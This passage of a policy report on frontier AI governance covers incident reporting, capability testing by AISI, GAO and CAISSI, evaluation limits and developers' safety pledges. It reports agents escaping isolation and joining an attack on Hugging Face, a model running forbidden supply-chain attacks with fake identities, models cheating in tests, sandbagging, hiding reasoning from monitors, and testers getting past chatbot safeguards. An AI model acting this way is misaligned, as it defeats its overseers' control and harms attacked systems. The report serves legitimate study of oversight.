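Even the shortest of these deadlines would have fallen after the attack ended, so none of the rules would have prevented it. An alert on 17 July, with a request that every frontier developer check whether its agents had contacted Hugging Face's systems, might still have helped OpenAI find the cause two or three days earlier and contain the agents sooner.

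An earlier event inside OpenAI could have served as a trigger. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. If OpenAI had written a safety case that relied on the agents' isolation, the first message would have weakened that case and counted as an incident under Ortega's definition. To report the incident at that point, OpenAI would have needed monitoring that caught the messages as they appeared.

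Ortega's regime as written would probably not have applied, because the agents were being tested and were not serving the public. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues published in April would have covered the incident, because they call for immediate escalation when a system evades its developer's control. Judging by the known dates, OpenAI could have applied that criterion on 20 July, without first working out how much damage its agents had done.

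### The Australian Medicare portal

The authorities took much longer to learn of the other incident, which involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government learned of it on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later.

A 24-hour rule might have shortened that delay to a day or made no difference, because the 24 hours start when the developer discovers the access. If the developer noticed the access when it happened, it would have had to tell the government by 1 July at the latest. If the developer found it in old records on 9 September, notice on 10 September would have met the deadline.

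A notification rule therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. If developers had to review their agents' activity on outside systems every week and report any problem within a day of finding it, the longest delay between an incident and its report would be about eight days, provided the review caught it. Without required reviews, a strict deadline could give a company a reason to look less often, because the deadline starts only when it finds a problem.

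The law also has to specify which government receives the notice. A developer that reported only to its own government could meet its deadline while officials in the affected country heard nothing. For an incident like this one, the notice should go to both governments at the same time, because the people who run the portal are the ones who can close the account, check the records and warn patients.

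## Who knows what about capabilities and vulnerabilities

To grade a model for cyberattack, somebody has to know what the model can do, how its safeguards fail, which real systems are open to attack, what hostile groups intend, and how much danger all developers' models add up to. If hostile groups try to use one model for an attack n times a year, the number of successful attacks is roughly

n × s × c × v,

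where s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, c is the chance that the model can then carry out an attack on a weak target, and v is the share of targets that are weak enough. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 1% get past the safeguards, the model succeeds 30% of the time, and 10% of targets are weak. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or about one successful attack every three years. (All four figures are invented.) Adding the results for every developer's models gives the total.

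A developer can measure s and c fairly well but has to guess n and v. If it assumed that 1% of targets were weak when the true figure was 10%, its estimate would be too low by a factor of ten, however good its tests were.

| Kind of knowledge | Developer | Government | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Knows most: has every version, the training records and all test results | Knows what it learns from models it gets to test | Same as government, within the access the developer allows |
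| How safeguards fail | Has usage logs, reports of jailbreaks and records of banned accounts | Can attack the safeguards itself, including covertly | Can attack the safeguards, often those of several companies |
| Which real systems are exposed | Knows its own network and some customers' | Knows most, though private owners hold many details | Knows little, unless it also does security work |
| What hostile groups intend | Sees what they try on its own service | Has intelligence and classified weapons information | Knows little |
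| What all developers' models add up to | Knows its own models and can test rivals' public ones | Could know most, if every developer gave it access | Knows part, but confidentiality terms may stop it from combining results |

### What developers can see

A developer has a model months before anyone else does and can test each version during training. Its engineers know what data the model learned from, which helps them tell a real ability from a memorised answer. They can also run experiments that the public version would refuse. Before OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the model built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

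Developers also learn something about hostile groups from usage logs. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes cases Anthropic found among its users, including a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims, and North Koreans who used Claude to get remote jobs at US technology firms under false pretences. Companies that investigate break-ins have their own evidence. In written testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), one company said that software exploits were the most common way attackers got in, among the intrusions it observes.

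A developer's logs cover only its own service, and its staff and software may not detect all the misuse there. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the company that made it.

### What governments can see

Governments' advantage in knowledge over companies is clearest for biological and nuclear weapons, because some of the relevant facts are classified. A company's testers may not know whether a model's answer about a weapon is useful or merely plausible, and people who do know may not be allowed to tell them.

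For cyberattacks, governments know more about the targets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on security and sees how they run their networks. In December 2026 its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, judged it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could autonomously compromise some share of British company networks, given the practices the centre commonly encounters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports his assessment. Testing a model can't produce that judgement, because it concerns the networks' vulnerabilities rather than the model's capabilities.

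A government can also compare companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI says the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. That estimate would help a developer decide how long to restrict a model, because the restriction gives defenders less time if a free equivalent will soon appear.

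Companies can get part of this view on their own. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each found weaknesses in the other's. But the exercise was voluntary and covered only two companies.

Government secrecy creates problems for developers as well as for the public. Under Executive Order 14409, a company can ask whether its model meets the classified cyber threshold, but it can't see the threshold. Its engineers can't learn from a "yes" which ability caused the result or what change would have led to a "no". A company that submits many models can at least work out that the threshold lies between the strongest model that fell short and the weakest that qualified, but a company submitting its first model has no earlier results to compare. Developers therefore have trouble planning safeguards around the threshold, and they can't point out mistakes in it.

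### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers. Its 2026 results are the best public evidence of what a government can learn from such access.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

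The harder task was The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network, that a model attacks in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

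The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* doesn't specify whether Anthropic's safeguards were on. This omission matters less for measuring the model's ability than for judging the product, since the model evidently didn't refuse.

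A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, at about 26% to 88% for The Last Ones and 7% to 65% for Cooling Tower. The results on The Last Ones therefore can't establish by themselves that the newer version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower also suggests it was.

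#### GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that its instructions had put off limits. The tests ran in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. To get malicious code accepted, Astra invented identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

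Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A test that checked only whether a model asks permission would have ranked Astra safest of the three.

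In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The model had to take control of the research network's Windows systems.

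Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are much firmer evidence than three in ten, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

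AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off internet access. It also ran the test without some defences that a real company might have: a security team watching the network, an important Windows protection, and recent software updates. A set-up mistake let both models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter safeguards and requires an extra security review for wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

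OpenAI's reply is fair about what customers can do, but it doesn't apply to theft or to a model acting without instructions. The NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Haigh also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

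#### What the outside tests added

OpenAI had already graded Astra as Critical. AISI's tests made that claim more credible but didn't reveal a danger the company had missed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the independent evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither solved any of the hardest group. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels, which presumably reflect difficulty for people, are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

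Outsiders without access to a model have much less evidence about what it can do. Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the abilities of Mythos Preview, and the research organisation Epoch AI compiled all the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* to try to settle the matter. A government that can run the model doesn't have to rely on the company's announcement or on its critics.

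Outside testing also brings dangers. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs (AISI). It had disabled the classifiers and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. It later documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributes two of them to its own model. AISI acknowledged that the actions may have occurred partly because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Any law that gives more testers access to models without safeguards should therefore set security requirements for those testers.

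### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

AISI mostly tests what a model can do with its protections removed. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, tested the protections on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using ordinary access and without telling the developers. Its investigators ran one test on each system, randomly assigning two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid.

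All four systems refused some requests or triggered other safeguards. The investigators got past these and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. They checked it with experts, research and site visits, and judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Some answers contained errors, such as inaccurate maps. GAO published the report on 18 November but withheld the prompts, the methods for bypassing safeguards, and which system gave which answers.

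GAO conceded that much of the information was already on the internet. But it argued that planning took hours instead of the weeks or months it might have taken, and that the systems could suggest ideas basic research wouldn't have turned up (CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026)).

As Anthropic pointed out, GAO had no comparison group using ordinary search, so it couldn't measure how much the systems had helped. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few tests for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the systems. The claim about weeks or months is therefore an informed guess.

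The other companies disputed different points:

- OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what investigators had added. It put the requests behind 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO had not verified that result.
- Google replied that the tests used earlier models and that its safeguards had since improved.
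- SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which it treats as less risky than free or foreign ones. It also said that it had strengthened its protections (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)).

Even if these replies are all accurate, GAO's main finding still holds that a determined member of the public could get past the safeguards on four leading products in less than a day. One success per product shows that s is above zero, but not by how much.

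Covert tests are useful because the developer can't prepare for them and they need no special access. But they leave gaps that only the company's records could fill. Two companies removed parts of GAO investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). A third suspended an account only after testing had ended. With the logs, GAO could have found out whether that company detected the investigators early but reacted slowly, or noticed nothing until the end.

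### The US testing centre

The main US government body for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements to test unreleased models from the leading developers, so lack of access isn't its main difficulty.

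CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). The sum hasn't changed in three years. Representative Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would double it, and he has said the centre will probably need closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress how hard it is to recruit specialists who could earn much more at a company.

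Staff are probably a tighter limit than computing costs. At the median cost of $168 a run, AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in tokens, but building the range took five months. Assuming a specialist costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 20 of them, who would have to cover cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control for every major developer.

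The centre also lacks a permanent leader. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISSI, became acting director (Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026)).

The public sees little of what the centre learns. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns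 Grow*. CAISI (2026) and AISI still released a joint assessment in July, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. For American models, the public has had to rely largely on the British institute.

In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

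Whichever is right, the arrangement weakens the democratic case for government-set levels. If CAISSI graded a model and told only the White House, outsiders would know less about that grade than about one a developer explains in a system card.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for months and can examine more than the finished model. METR's discovery of the agents' unauthorised message board, after the Hugging Face attack, shows why this access is useful. Nobody could have found the board by questioning the released model, because it concerned how the company was running its agents.

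Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used outside evaluators to check their safety practices. An embedded role at Anthropic could give METR evidence about those practices before an incident instead of after one. The role's value would depend on whether METR's staff could read agents' activity records, question employees and choose what to investigate. A group with such a role at several companies could also see which weaknesses the companies shared, if its contracts allowed it to compare them.

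Embedding evaluators with developers avoids CAISI's problems with pay and political control. But the Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, for example, restrict what it can publish. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn a great deal that never reaches whoever sets the risk and alert levels. A law could fix this fairly cheaply by giving evaluators the right to report to a regulator, even when they can't publish.

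### What access does not reveal

Testers with complete access can still get the wrong answer, because a test measures what a model did under particular conditions.

One condition is how much computation the tester allows. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Unless the model had worked differently under a tighter limit, the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for its expert-level challenges would have ended at least half of those runs before they succeeded, and the same model would have looked much weaker. Better tools or a human guide could raise the results further, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

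AISI therefore describes its results as a minimum. It also overestimated how hard its own test, Zero Energy, would be. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. A test that every new model solves no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, so its builders have to make a new one.

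Cheating can make a test overstate or understate a model's abilities. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve a goal, and every model it tested did so at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file hasn't shown that it can break into a network, but finding a way around the test may itself be evidence of a dangerous ability.

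#### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI called this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations, because Astra may have acted differently after detecting signs that its surroundings weren't real.

To detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators usually read the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated for alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 (Forkast). The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise them just as often but mention it less.

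The second possibility is harder to dismiss with Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected, which testers call sandbagging.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. An earlier edition of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models could sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. So there is no good reason to assume that Astra hid abilities from its testers. But the testers might not have noticed if it had, which is a good reason to give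 less weight to a low score.

A developer or embedded evaluator with access to training records can check whether a score fell suddenly between two versions, or retrain the model on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears. An outside tester who can only send prompts can't run either check.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

These problems explain why developers sometimes report that they can't rule out a dangerous ability. A negative test reduces the probability of the ability without bringing it to zero. Suppose that before testing, experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The tests would detect the ability 80% of the time if it were there, and they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is

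0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

If the tests detect the ability only half the time because the model recognises some of them, the remaining probability that it has the ability is 0.15/0.85 ≈ 18%.

Whether 8% is low enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of applying strict safeguards to a model that didn't need them, and L the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. Strict safeguards are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above C/(C + L). If C is $100 million and L is $10 billion, the cut-off is about 1%, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous. If L were only $500 million, the cut-off would be about 17% and the developer could use the lower level.

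The testers can supply the 8%, but they have no special authority over L, which includes the value of other people's lives.

OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra before its grade was settled, whereas Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.6 as below its automated-research threshold despite growing doubt. The dangers were different, so the two companies could both have been right. But a common scheme should specify in advance whether stricter controls apply while a model's grade is uncertain.

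Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argues for larger safety margins at the higher levels, as the Oxford memo does, and would also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. She worries about false negatives, where a dangerous model is graded too low and so gets too few safeguards.

If any doubt about a serious ability put a model on the top level, nearly every frontier model would end up there, because almost no such ability can be ruled out completely. People could then no longer use the level to identify which models need the most care. Requiring the probability that a model has the ability to be above a stated cut-off avoids this, even if that probability is a rough expert estimate.

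For models above the cut-off, whoever sets the levels should provisionally require the higher level's safeguards, and the developer should have to name the evidence that would justify lowering the grade. Setting a date for the next tests would keep the decision from being put off indefinitely. If the date passes without new evidence, the higher level should stay in force. This gives the developer a reason to find better tests, since any delay prolongs the stricter safeguards. Alert levels should instead lapse by default, because many of the events behind them pass, whereas an ability that a model may have doesn't disappear after a few months.

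### Which decisions need inside knowledge

Placing a model on a level depends more on inside knowledge than the other three decisions in a graded scheme. Whoever does it must be able to run the unreleased model at length, without safeguards, and must know how it was trained. The developer still shouldn't do this alone, because it may lack the classified information needed to judge a test of the model's weapons-related capabilities.

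Defining the levels and the acceptable risk requires public judgement above all. The drafters also have to learn from testers what can be measured, or they will write thresholds that nobody can apply. They can learn this from published methods and expert advice, without access to any company's models.

Fixing the safeguards requires knowledge from both the developer and government agencies. The developer knows how its filters fail, and the agencies know which hospitals, banks and power companies couldn't withstand an attack that got through.

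The last decision involves both checking a developer's compliance and deciding whether to stop a release. Checking compliance requires access to the developer's models, records and staff. Deciding whether to stop a release requires weighing the benefits people would lose against a danger that may be uncertain. Companies' conflicts of interest are another reason to leave that judgment to a public authority.

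Compulsory access would help with placing and checking. AISI's tests depend on developers' cooperation, and a company under pressure could stop cooperating or provide a weaker version of the model. A legal right to test would prevent that. A right to see training records and usage logs would go further, and would have let GAO answer the questions it was left with.

Developers would keep much of their advantage even if examiners had a right to every record. Developers' staff work with a model every day as it develops and know which odd results deserve a second look, while examiners would still have to know which records to request. The staff would also still outnumber the examiners, who could often earn much more by working for a developer.

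## How interests and pressure affect where the line is drawn

Developers know the most about their models, but they earn money by selling them and may lose customers to rivals if they delay a release. Officials don't sell models, but they may want fast economic growth, an advantage over China or good relations with large companies. Levels are written in advance partly to keep these interests out of decisions about particular models. Keeping to a level that no model has reached costs nothing, so the informative cases are those where a strict line was expensive or soon would be.

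### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI notes that this implied the company would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared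 by the time such studies ended.

Anthropic had also expected governments to respond as models became more dangerous, but found that they now gave priority to competitiveness and growth. It doubted that one company could build the safeguards for the higher levels alone, citing RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

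One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

GovAI reports that Anthropic also had an incentive under its old policy not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. In any graded scheme, making a level stricter can make the grading less honest if the company that grades the model also has to meet the level's requirements. Anthropic responded by softening the consequences, but the same argument could also support giving the grading to someone outside the company.

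The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy was much more permissive. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then invest in persuading the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pledge was binding.

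Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but withdrew two promises about protections it had yet to build. It had committed to protection at about SL4 for more dangerous models, which it now only recommends to the industry. It had also promised to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic feared a situation in which it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, but by its own account this had not yet happened.

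People who have studied the change disagree about how bad it was. GovAI had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and prefers an honest revision to a promise the company would break or argue its way around. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. But he argues that others had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. This harm is easy to underestimate, because rivals have little reason to make sacrifices in response to a commitment if the developer can withdraw it shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

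### OpenAI's adjustment provision

OpenAI wrote its own exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions:

1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
2. It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
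4. It keeps its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the provision. The other conditions would still let a developer weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a dangerous model, and a careless rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. The developer could let its own rate fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that determined attackers will simply use the rival's model, so the overall risk has hardly changed. But 40 in 100 attempts on its own model would now succeed instead of one. If several developers reasoned this way, the least careful company would in effect set the level of safeguards for all of them.

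The provision still appears to be in force, since OpenAI has apparently not yet published its rewritten Preparedness Framework, but the new version may drop it. Much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models are now approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Delays that no published level required

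Developers have also accepted expensive delays. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which gives up when it meets an obstacle, and one that keeps going but may do things nobody authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

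Many customers would probably have paid for a more persistent model despite this fault, so the decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product for safety. It is weaker evidence about published risk levels, because OpenAI didn't hold the model back over a High or Critical grade, and outsiders can't look up the standard it failed.

OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and days before the announcement it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on two US government websites. Its president signed the White House Accord the day after the announcement. A release followed by another incident could have hurt the company far more than the delay, so caution may have been in its commercial interest. In November OpenAI described the decision as part of a wider policy of pacing its models, and acknowledged that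 its new requirements slow releases.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the training delay. He said it had helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

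WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is "substantial". He estimates that US developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay did the year before. A safety rule that sets a fixed number of days therefore gives up more progress as development speeds up, which is also when people are most likely to need the time.

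Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days for a law but adopted only 14 for Anthropic. For a company that produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, while 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by a third to a half. The gap roughly indicates how much less cautious Anthropic thinks it has to be when acting alone than under a law that binds its competitors too. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait over time.

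Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company listed on the stock market. This one-day rise can't establish that investors reward caution, because they may have been buying in response to rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these rumours had been circulating over the weekend. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

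Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted a safety framework after Anthropic did, which gives his argument some support. His critics focus more on the acceleration. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

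In the same essay, Amodei asks for a law against training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This closely resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every developer. GovAI had argued that a company worried about acting alone should push harder for regulation. Anthropic now seems to be doing so, which makes its stated reason for dropping the pledge more believable. Its support for such a law also amounts to admitting that competition had made its own line less strict than the one it thinks the industry needs.

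### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Kahn (2026) reported that the legal basis was national security export controls. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, called a "deemed export", so the order covered foreign nationals in American offices as well as customers abroad.

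The export order also covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

Asokan (2026) explains in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* that the government's stated concern was that people could jailbreak Fable and Mythos and use them for malicious purposes. That concern is reasonable, but it wasn't specific to these two models. GAO's investigators had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Officials may have thought Fable and Mythos were dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than other models, but they had published no threshold that would let anyone check.

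Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes how officials let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 on a limited basis a few days before they lifted the export controls altogether. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that it no longer needed a licence for exports of either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including deemed exports. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

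*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* (Washington Examiner) reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. If so, the suspension worked as a hazard level is supposed to, by keeping the company from selling the models until it protected them better. But without a published standard, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the new safeguards made the models safe enough or whether officials gave way. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

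The episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading developer within hours when it wants to. It is much weaker evidence of whether a government would keep to a risk level, because there was no stated level. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made the review of frontier models voluntary. In September he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and described fears that AI could endanger humanity as a "hoax", CBS News reports.

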